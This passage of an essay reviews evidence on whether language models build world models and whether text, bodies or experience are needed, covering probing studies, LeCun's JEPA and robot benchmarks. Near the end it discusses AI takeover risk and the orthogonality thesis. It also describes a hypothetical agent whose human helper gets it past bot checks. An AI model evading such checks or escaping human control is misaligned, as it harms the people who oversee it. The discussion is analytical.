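Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the transcript records everything that happens in the game, whereas a paragraph about a kitchen, for example, leaves out nearly everything in the room.

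### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark studied models trained on ordinary text rather than games. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict where or when each belonged. The table gives their results on names they had not used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

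| What the probe predicted | Names in the dataset | R², smallest model | R², largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
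| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes did worst on New York, where many of the names belong to schools and housing projects that people seldom write about. The largest model did better than the smallest on every row, with the greatest relative improvement on New York.

Gurnee and Tegmark then trained the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from its neighbours but in the wrong position on the globe. They treat this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude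 and longitude, but they could not rule out that the model has only a hierarchy of regions. When they left out one borough of New York, the error was 0.43, which is close to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the models use this information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, the activity of a single unit follows the release dates of artworks. Holding that unit at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Places and dates are ingredients of a world model, and Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, without claiming to have shown it, that the models combine them into something that represents causes and effects.

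### Colour, and the convergence of text and image models

Colour is a harder test than maps, because a map is easy to put into words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared text models' representations of colour words with a standard three-dimensional space of colours, in which orange lies between red and yellow. They found that the two arrangements correspond. They thought a complete match unlikely, because how people use colour words depends on more than perception. For example, people call wine "white" when it is yellow.

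Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much broader claim. They argue that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they report that larger language models and larger vision models agree more about which things are alike. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, explain how to measure this. Researchers take about a thousand photographs with captions, give the photographs to a vision model, and give the captions to a language model. For each item i, they list the k items that each model represents as most similar to it, and count how many appear on both lists:

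alignment = average over all i of |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

With k = 10, a photograph of fried rice and its caption score 0.3 if they share three neighbours. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about a trend in such scores, and two models can become more alike while still differing greatly.

Other evidence suggests that the correspondence is close enough to be useful. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected a vision model to a language model by training only a single linear mapping between them, leaving both models unchanged. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them.

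*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to how models' representations affect their output. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using some of the words, they then fitted a rotation to map one model's directions onto another's, and it worked approximately for the rest. When they rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's activations for part of an image, the second model reported a different object there.

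The models probably agree because captions and photographs depend on the same world. People group fried rice with omelettes in writing because they see and eat them together. But someone still has to fit the rotation between the models, using words whose directions are available in both. Text seems to provide most of the arrangement, but not how to line it up with what a camera sees. Harnad thought that a learner who had grounded about a thousand words could get the rest from definitions. These results fit his view, except that here the arrangement came before the connection to images.

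### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can pass many tests of this kind without a coherent picture of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

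Vafa and colleagues propose a stricter test. Two taxi routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations. If a model allows a left turn after one route but forbids it after the other, it doesn't represent both routes as leading to the same corner. The test scores models from 0 to 1 on this measure, called compression. The researchers also check whether a model tells different positions apart.

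Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model saw only the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi trips. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and it found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Its compression score was 0.10. The researchers then forced detours that a driver with a street map would have recovered from, by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66% when the chance of replacement at each step was 1%, and to 6% when it was 10%.

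A model trained on random wandering through the same streets did better, scoring 0.50 on compression and completing 51% of trips even with a 75% chance of a detour at each step. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside this second model. They could identify the taxi's position from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another corner, the model usually produced a turn that suited the new corner. The bad routes came from errors in tracking the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and when the taxi has made many moves but is still far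 from its destination, the pattern for the current corner can become too weak to stand out from the others. The test rides started a median of 32 moves from their destinations, compared with about 9 in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

A test of behaviour can miss a map that a model does have. But even with their own methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position for only 13% to 17% of intersections in the models trained on efficient routes. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random legal games passed their tests, while one trained on tournament games failed. In both cases, the models learned more about their world from aimless moves than from skilled ones.

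This may be a problem for learning from text, because most writing is closer to skilled performance. People write for a purpose and leave out what their readers can take for granted. But these were small models trained on only one kind of data, and the web contains much more than efficient routes. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but its compression score was only 0.21. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its score is mainly useful as evidence that a model can answer correctly without having a coherent picture.

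The orbits of planets provide another example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict planets' paths, which it did accurately. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of information about the forces involved. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in training sets as large as 20 billion tokens, and starts from the observation that its cause was unclear.

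Johannes Kepler also described planetary orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity. Knowing the law is still useful, because it applies to rockets and falling apples as well as planets. Vafa and colleagues found that models with a stronger tendency towards the true world model also did better on new tasks that depended on that world model. Unlike their orbit model, a language model doesn't have to discover Newton's law, because the law is in its training text. The orbit study casts doubt on whether predicting well would be enough for a model to discover laws that nobody has written down.

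### Sensory and motor features

The most direct evidence of a sensory gap comes from Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Human Behaviour*, who compared language models' ratings of words with people's. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, text-only models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and did less well on sensory and motor features. A non-sensory feature might be how pleasant "holiday" is, and a motor feature might be how much "kick" involves the foot.

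Wang and colleagues suspected that text-trained models hold some sensory information that shows up only when prompted. They gave captions to Qwen3, a family of text-only models, with an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. After the model wrote a continuation, they compared its average activations with those of a vision model given the matching photograph and an audio model given matching sounds. The instruction to imagine seeing brought Qwen3 closer to the vision model and further from the audio model, and the instruction to imagine hearing did the opposite.

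One of the captions was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the nearest captions included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre and a species of lizard. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were other foods. Removing the sensory words from such continuations lowered the agreement with both the vision and audio models. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered the agreement with the vision model, so the details had to suit the scene.

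Telling the model to imagine the scene modestly improved its answers to yes-or-no questions about images it knew only from captions, raising the score from 64.8 to 67.1. The study shows that text-only models contain more sensory structure than a quick test reveals. However, the instruction brings out a description of how something looks, which the model could learn to write from people who had seen it.

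If missing senses caused the gap, training on images should help. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models, including vision-language models paired with the text models they were built on. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder, or which way the opening of a "7" faces after a 45-degree turn. In four pairs, the vision-language model beat its text-only partner by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

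The scores varied among the senses rather than dividing simply between sensory and non-sensory knowledge. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% of the questions right, against 86% for people. It got 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, where people got 88%, but 60% on visual questions, where people got 85%. Text apparently contains plenty of information about properties such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The models did worst on questions about turning, folding and cutting shapes and about the positions of body parts, which suggests a weakness in spatial reasoning more than a lack of facts about how things look.

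These figures have limitations. The human scores came from seven graduate students, who got only 66% on one set of colour questions, so some of the official answers may be debatable. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Further text-only training on the same kind of question raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 58% to 79% on questions held back from training, so much of the gap was not due to lacking eyes. But the retrained model still scored only 67% on the three spatial categories, compared with 91% for people.

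Yang and colleagues also tested whether models represent a sensory word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite, such as "small" being closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, an old text-only model, had the best overall score at 72%. CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, was best on visual words at 75%, so images may help more when a model trains on them from the start. The test is crude, because opposites are often spelled alike and appear in the same sentences. Many models, for example, put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

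### What people blind from birth learn from language

People who have never seen offer a comparison that doesn't involve machines. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what the two groups knew about how animals look. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that the groups agreed on most aspects of appearance but differed on colour. Yang and colleagues report that the blind participants had significant difficulty grouping and sorting animals by colour.

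Colour seems an odd exception at first, since facts like "flamingos are pink" are easy to state. One explanation is that blind people infer much of what they know instead of remembering descriptions. Someone who learns that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, wings and a beak, but not what colour it is. They have to learn each animal's colour separately, and they may never hear it or may have no reason to remember it.

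Blind people differ from language models in two ways that limit the comparison. They can touch a cat, hear a horse, and judge size with their own bodies, as Yang and colleagues point out, so they don't learn about shape from language alone. Language models also learn from far more text. By Xie and Alanwar's figures, a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model is trained on. A model can learn the colours of hundreds of animals from sentences that no single person would ever come across, so the blind participants' trouble with colour doesn't predict that models will get animal colours wrong. The study still shows that a person can learn a great deal about how things look without ever seeing them.

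Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a table that speakers share. Text contains the numbers and the relations among them, but each reader's senses supply the contents of the entries. This comparison helps explain why text conveys some things much better than others. Text conveys relations well if people often write about them, such as where famous cities are, when a song came out, or that pineapples are rougher than pears. A complete record of events in a small world can also convey that world's rules. Text does worse with things people usually check by looking or moving, such as where an elbow goes when the arm turns, and with regularities that nobody has stated.

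Text leaves out even more than these failures suggest. Xie and Alanwar estimate that human speech carries about 39 bits per second and the retina outputs roughly 10 million, so a description can capture only a tiny part of a scene. Text also lacks facts that no one has recorded, such as where a particular person left the keys this morning, and a model can get these only from new input. Nor does text contain what red looks like, however many sentences mention it. Philosophers dispute whether a system needs that experience to mean anything by "red", but it can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones without it, using a camera and a measurement of wavelength.

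## What experience and bodily skill might add

Someone could read everything written about cycling and still fall off at the first attempt. The gaps in text described so far were mostly missing information, such as where an elbow goes when the arm turns. Several critics think text also leaves out skill, which they consider more important, and that reasoning depends on skill. If they are right, a system that has never acted in the world will fail at demanding tasks, regardless of how its words get their meaning. Unlike Searle's and Harnad's arguments, this would directly support the claim about ability.

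### Skill that rules do not capture

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how a beginner becomes an expert. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named. After some practice, the driver also listens to the engine. An experienced driver changes gear while talking to a passenger and usually can't say what prompted it. On the Dreyfuses' account, this driver has stopped using rules and responds directly to the situation, rather than applying the old rule very fast. Hubert Dreyfus called this skilled coping.

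His argument that no set of rules could replace it goes roughly as follows.

1. Every practical rule has exceptions. "Change up at 20 mph" is bad advice on a steep hill.
2. A rule that lists the exceptions has exceptions of its own.
3. So a driver who had only rules would need further rules, without end, to know when each one applied.
4. People avoid this because they can see what matters in a situation, and they owe that ability to their bodies, their needs and long practice.
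5. A program that only follows rules therefore cannot do what skilled people do.

The first three steps were strong objections to the AI of the time, when programmers tried to write down what experts know. They are much weaker objections to a neural network, which learns from examples, as the driver does. Dreyfus recognized this, and in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) he argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared human needs and had a similar body that could be hurt. That argument depends entirely on step 4, and it leaves open whether a system could generalize differently from people and still succeed, in which case its mistakes might be strange but not frequent.

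In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people don't notice the processing behind them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, add socializing and recognizing emotions to the list of hard tasks.

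Moravec's paradox, which sceptics often cite, supports their objection less than they think. The objection requires intellectual and physical ability to depend on each other, but Moravec's evidence is that machines can have one without the other. That is a good reason not to infer from a model's exam results that it could clear a table, or from a robot's clumsiness that the model running it would be bad at chemistry.

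The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell claims that intelligence does depend on the body. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), her paper on AI researchers' frequent overconfidence, lists four fallacies, the last of which is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that human thought draws on the same systems as perception, action and emotion. If so, copying only the abstract part of thinking might leave out what makes it work. But this research is about minds that evolved to run bodies, and machines may not share their limits. Many children need their fingers to learn to count, for example, but a calculator can do arithmetic without fingers.

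### The limits of language

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, reject the idea that all knowledge could be written down as sentences. They say language is one of several ways to represent things, each better suited to some kinds of information than others. A musical score, for example, differs from a recording of the music, and both differ from being able to play it. Language is good for describing separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poor for describing irregular shapes, the workings of a complicated mechanism, or the movements of a surfer on a particular wave.

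Browning and LeCun credit language models with some real understanding, because predicting the answer to a word problem often requires solving it. But they consider this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the professor's jargon. Human readers get more out of a sentence because they already have a nonlinguistic understanding of its subject. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained.

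Some of Browning and LeCun's evidence is out of date. They wrote that such systems could explain long division without being able to do it, and could remember only about a paragraph. Neither is true of current models, so those were limits of the 2022 models rather than of language itself. Their point about surfing holds up better. They also say that neural networks are very good at learning the kind of know-how that language conveys badly. They object to the training data, which is why LeCun thinks he can do better with other data.

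### A child's eyes and a library

LeCun supports this with a calculation. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's notes, records one version. It estimates the amount of text a large language model trains on by multiplying about 10¹³ tokens by 0.75 words per token and two bytes per token. (The units don't quite match, but leaving out the 0.75 would change the result only slightly.) For visual input, it counts about 16,000 waking hours by age four, with a million nerve fibres from each eye carrying ten bytes a second each.

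Text: 10¹³ × 0.75 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The ratio is about 77, though LeCun, using rounder figures, puts it at 50. He adds that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read all the text. He concludes that text carries too little information, and that there is too little of it, for anyone to learn how the world works from it.

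The result depends heavily on the figure of ten bytes per fibre. At one byte, the child's total falls to about 10¹⁴. Xie and Alanwar's estimate for the retina, 10 million bits a second, gives nearly the same total. By July 2026, LeCun was putting the text and the child's vision at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report on a talk he gave in Paris. On those figures the child has seen as much as the model has read, not 50 times more. That is still striking, since millions of people wrote the text, but the argument can no longer depend on the child having more data.

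The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches a parent cook. LeCun replies, according to Le's notes, that redundancy helps because a system that learns by prediction needs its data to be partly predictable. He is right, but if redundancy is what makes video useful, the number of bytes doesn't measure its usefulness.

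The comparison also leaves out machines trained on large amounts of video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model that LeCun helped to build at Meta. Its training collection contained more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old. At four frames a second and 256 by 256 pixels, a million hours is nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes before compression, more than LeCun's highest figure for the child. The robot controller built from the model picks up a cup about two times in three. So if machines lack something that a four-year-old knows, the amount of visual data is unlikely to be the reason.

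People blind from birth receive almost none of the data in LeCun's sum, yet apart from gaps such as colour they reason as well as anyone. In a comment on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reader proposes that any comparison like LeCun's should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that models train on. Blind people's reasoning is evidence against the importance of eyesight, but because they also learn through touch and movement, it isn't evidence against the importance of having a body.

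The comparison reverses if we count words instead of bytes, because models train on far more text than any person takes in. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by age four, and the corpus in LeCun's sum contains some 70,000 times as many. Children's other experience may make up the difference, or evolution may have given them a better way of learning, but counting bytes or words can't distinguish between these explanations.

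Children also choose their own actions and see what follows. A toddler who drops a spoon from a high chair ten times is running an experiment, but a million hours of video shows only what other people chose to do and film. This is a better argument for experience than the arithmetic, and LeCun's technical programme partly reflects it.

### Predicting without drawing the picture

LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess at details nobody could know, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of the scene and learns to leave such details out. Assran and colleagues trained one such system, V-JEPA 2.

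1. Software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, the abstract representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the representation of the hidden patches.
4. A copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and computes what the representation should have been. Training then reduces the difference.

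In symbols, training minimizes

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

over the hidden patches. Here x is the visible part of the clip, y the whole clip, Δ the positions of the hidden patches, E the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the copy. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. There is an easy way to cheat: an encoder that gave every clip the same numbers would make prediction perfect and the representation useless. To prevent this, the copy's parameters follow the encoder's as a slow running average, and training never adjusts them directly.

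At this stage the model can fill in missing parts of a video but cannot predict what an action would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, each paired with the gripper's position. This predictor learned to produce the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

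To plan, the robot needs a photograph of the goal, such as the cup on the far side of the table. The system samples hundreds of possible movements and imagines the outcome of each. It then scores them by the distance between the imagined representation and that of the goal photograph:

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where a is the movement, s the gripper's position and z the representation of the current frame. It samples again around the best candidates, repeats this several times, carries out the winning movement, looks at the new scene and starts over. Looking again after every movement makes up for a lot of inaccuracy. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres and the model preferred about 5, which costs the arm an extra step but still gets it there.

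Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a controller trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements. Each figure is the average result from the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
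| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is good evidence for LeCun's narrower claim that predicting summaries works better for planning than predicting pictures, at least with the systems of 2025.

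It is weaker evidence that watching video gives a machine common sense. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied photographs of the intermediate stages (the cup in the gripper, then the cup near its destination), and the system moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done the hard part of planning, which is deciding what to do first. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. They note that errors build up as the model predicts further ahead, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

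LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which aims to build world models for industry. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported in March 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion without a product or a research result of its own. In September Michael Rabbat, a vice-president at the company who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's approach therefore has to be judged by the academic papers he has co-authored.

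Some of this research is encouraging. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels. The model performs competitively on a range of simulated control tasks and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, adds a mathematical result. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), a version of the architecture will recover the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell curve and the data covers the possibilities evenly.

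The second condition matters for any argument about experience. Klindt and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the learned representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the data came from a controller pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi routes and Othello games, where models learned more from aimless moves than from skilled ones. So experience alone may not be enough, and a robot that spent years doing one job well could learn less about its surroundings than a toddler does by playing.

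Other results show that these models are still fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which LeCun also co-wrote, tested several on pushing a T-shaped block into position. Most succeeded far less often after mild changes to the scene's appearance, or when more than a few irrelevant coloured squares were added. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested how far ahead such a model can reliably tell an expert's actions from random ones, and found that the model is a useful guide only when the target lies close to the end of the sequence it predicts. Fetching a spoon from a closed drawer would be awkward for such a planner, because opening the drawer doesn't make the scene look any more like the target picture of a spoon on the table.

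LeCun also expects these systems to be easier to control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that, by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish the goals people give them. That describes the planning formula accurately, but the formula measures only the distance to the goal photograph, so a plan that knocks over a glass outside the picture scores as well as one that doesn't.

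### Language models with robot bodies

If text-trained models lack something that bodies teach, that should show when they control a robot. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical jobs, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and gave them tasks involved in delivering butter, such as finding the right package and waiting for someone to take it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%.

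Conventional software drove the wheels, so dexterity had little to do with the failures. The models struggled most with planning movements through several places and with understanding what the people around them needed. A model that Google had trained specially for reasoning about physical spaces did no better than the general ones. These failures support Browning and LeCun more than clumsiness would, because they are failures of judgement about an ordinary room. They also fit the weakness in spatial reasoning that Yang and colleagues found with written questions. The 40% figure is from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

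Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model helps when people do the physical work. Two teams of employees with no background in robotics had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, one more than the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, which mostly requires finding and writing the right software, and Claude knew a lot about such software despite having no body. With only two teams, the difference could partly be due to who was on them.

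Another approach is to train a language model further until it outputs movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system built this way from Gemini 2.0. After at most 100 demonstrations of each new short task, the system succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of the eight tasks. These are the developer's own tests, and the robot had already practised a great deal on other tasks. Still, the choice to start from a language model suggests that knowledge from text and pictures is of some use for action.

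The newest claims are more ambitious and harder to check. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Odyssey-3, a world model that the Californian company Odyssey trained on internet video, recorded video games and physics simulators. Odyssey says that the model has controlled several robot arms after a few tens of hours of demonstrations, and that the arms recovered from failed grasps even though the demonstrations included no failed grasps. The company's headline score of 66.1 on a test of physical prediction came from generating eight videos for each problem and picking one. Without the picking, the score was 63.4. The public version only generates interactive scenes, so nobody outside the company can yet repeat the robot results.

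### Experience without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept much of what the critics say about text but deny that a body is the remedy. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, and grounding as symbols getting consistent values from something outside the symbols. They treat intelligence as consisting of four abilities and ask what each one needs.

- Motivation needs a way of ranking some situations above others. The ranking must come from outside the symbols, but human ratings of a model's answers can supply it.
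- Prediction needs no grounding at all, as language models show.
- Understanding causes needs interaction. A system must act, see what changes and act again, in surroundings that behave consistently.
- Learning from experience needs a measure of success and a way to improve on it. Programs have had both in chess and Go, where they reached superhuman play without bodies.

They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. As an example, they imagine a language model with files for memory, the ability to write its own tools and access to the internet. Someone asks it to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It looks for programming work to sell, builds small products, compares what each method earns and expands the best one. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets past checks designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

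The thought experiment shows that the task doesn't require the system to have a body of its own. It can't show that a language model would succeed, because Ma and Narayanan stipulate that the agent is "implemented optimally". The conclusion also depends on how intelligence is defined. One definition they cite, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Many environments are physical, such as kitchens, farms and operating theatres, and a critic could say that a system helpless in all of them is not very intelligent. For the claim about ability, which tasks such a system could do matters more than whether it counts as intelligent.

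Ma and Narayanan argue that digital surroundings need not carry too little information, because digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are frequent enough, and human senses have limited resolution anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that digital data must always be too coarse, but it doesn't show that any existing digital environment carries as much information as a street. They concede this, and expect AI to arise first from embodiment because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, though they deny that intelligence requires it.

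How much simulated practice can teach depends on how closely the simulation matches the real thing. A program that plays Go against itself practises under exactly the rules it will face in a match. No one has an exact simulator of a kitchen, so some researchers train models to imitate one. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a system from Abu Dhabi that takes a scene and a written action and generates a video of the predicted result. Its developers want AI agents to practise inside it. Eric Xing, who leads the work, agrees with LeCun about text and says that nobody learns to swim from theory alone. It is also unclear whether anyone could learn to swim in a generated video, since an agent that practised there would learn the simulator's mistakes along with its physics.

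In software, a language model can have the kind of experience that Dreyfus's driver had, with real consequences and thousands of repetitions. A program that crashes during the model's training has really failed, and any change that fixes it would also fix it for a customer. Mathematics with automatic proof checking is similar. The argument that text-trained systems lack experience is therefore weakest for work on computers and much stronger for work with materials and people.

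### What each side should expect

LeCun's position is unusually easy to test. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 panel *Debating technology*, he said that language models could not understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason, or plan in complex ways. He expected a new kind of architecture to emerge within three to five years. Only the first of these four limitations obviously concerns bodies. If he is right about the other three, language models should keep failing at long, unfamiliar projects even when all the work is on a screen, and more practice on screens should not help much. Steady success at such projects would be strong evidence against his view, regardless of progress in robotics.

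Ma and Narayanan should expect models to keep improving at digital work through digital practice, while robots lag and need far more data for each gain. It would count against their view if the gains stopped wherever there was no automatic test or clear score, since they think a system gets its sense of better and worse from such feedback. If Dreyfus is right, a system without human needs should sometimes miss what matters in a new situation even when it has every relevant fact, as did the models that failed to wait for someone to take the butter.

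All of them agree that robots will struggle in kitchens, so another clumsy robot would do little to resolve the disagreement. A better test would be to give a language model a lot of robot experience and then measure its performance on tasks with no physical content, such as planning a budget or finding the flaw in a contract. If thought rests on bodily skill, as Mitchell suspects, the model should improve at these tasks too. If it improves only at handling objects, then bodily skill is one ability among many, and a system could lack it and still be very good at the rest.

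## Does lack of understanding make a system less dangerous?

A chess program can beat the best human players without understanding anything about kings or wars, or even what the pieces look like. But chess is a small, closed world, and a system would have to succeed in a much larger one to cause a catastrophe. Whether a lack of understanding offers any protection there depends on whether the danger would come from what a system understands or from what it accomplishes.

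### What the risk argument means by intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon set out the standard two-premise argument for AI risk in order to attack it.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Neither premise mentions understanding, so the argument could rely on an assumption about understanding only through its use of the word "intelligence".

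The second premise is known as the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a result, as a burglar does when he sees a ladder in the yard and realises he could use it to reach an upstairs window.

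Bostrom separates this skill from being sensible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He might book a root canal without anaesthetic for next Tuesday. His preferences may be irrational, but he could be excellent at planning around them, and Bostrom counts only the planning as intelligence. Bostrom chose this narrow definition to predict what different kinds of systems would do. He even allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires.

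The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Müller and Cannon quote, similarly defines something as intelligent, roughly, to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He left open whether it would have conscious experience. He thought a machine could have the "true intentionality" that Searle denied to programs, but said the question seemed irrelevant to his concerns.

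So the standard argument doesn't assume that a dangerous system would understand anything. But Bostrom's definition can't show that a highly capable system without understanding is possible. A sceptic can accept the definition and reply that nothing without understanding will ever plan well enough to be dangerous. That claim about which machines can exist needs its own evidence.

### Whether consciousness matters

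Some people who say that a language model doesn't understand mean that it has no inner experience. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales. He argues that, to a first approximation, the danger a system poses rises with its intelligence and doesn't depend on its consciousness.

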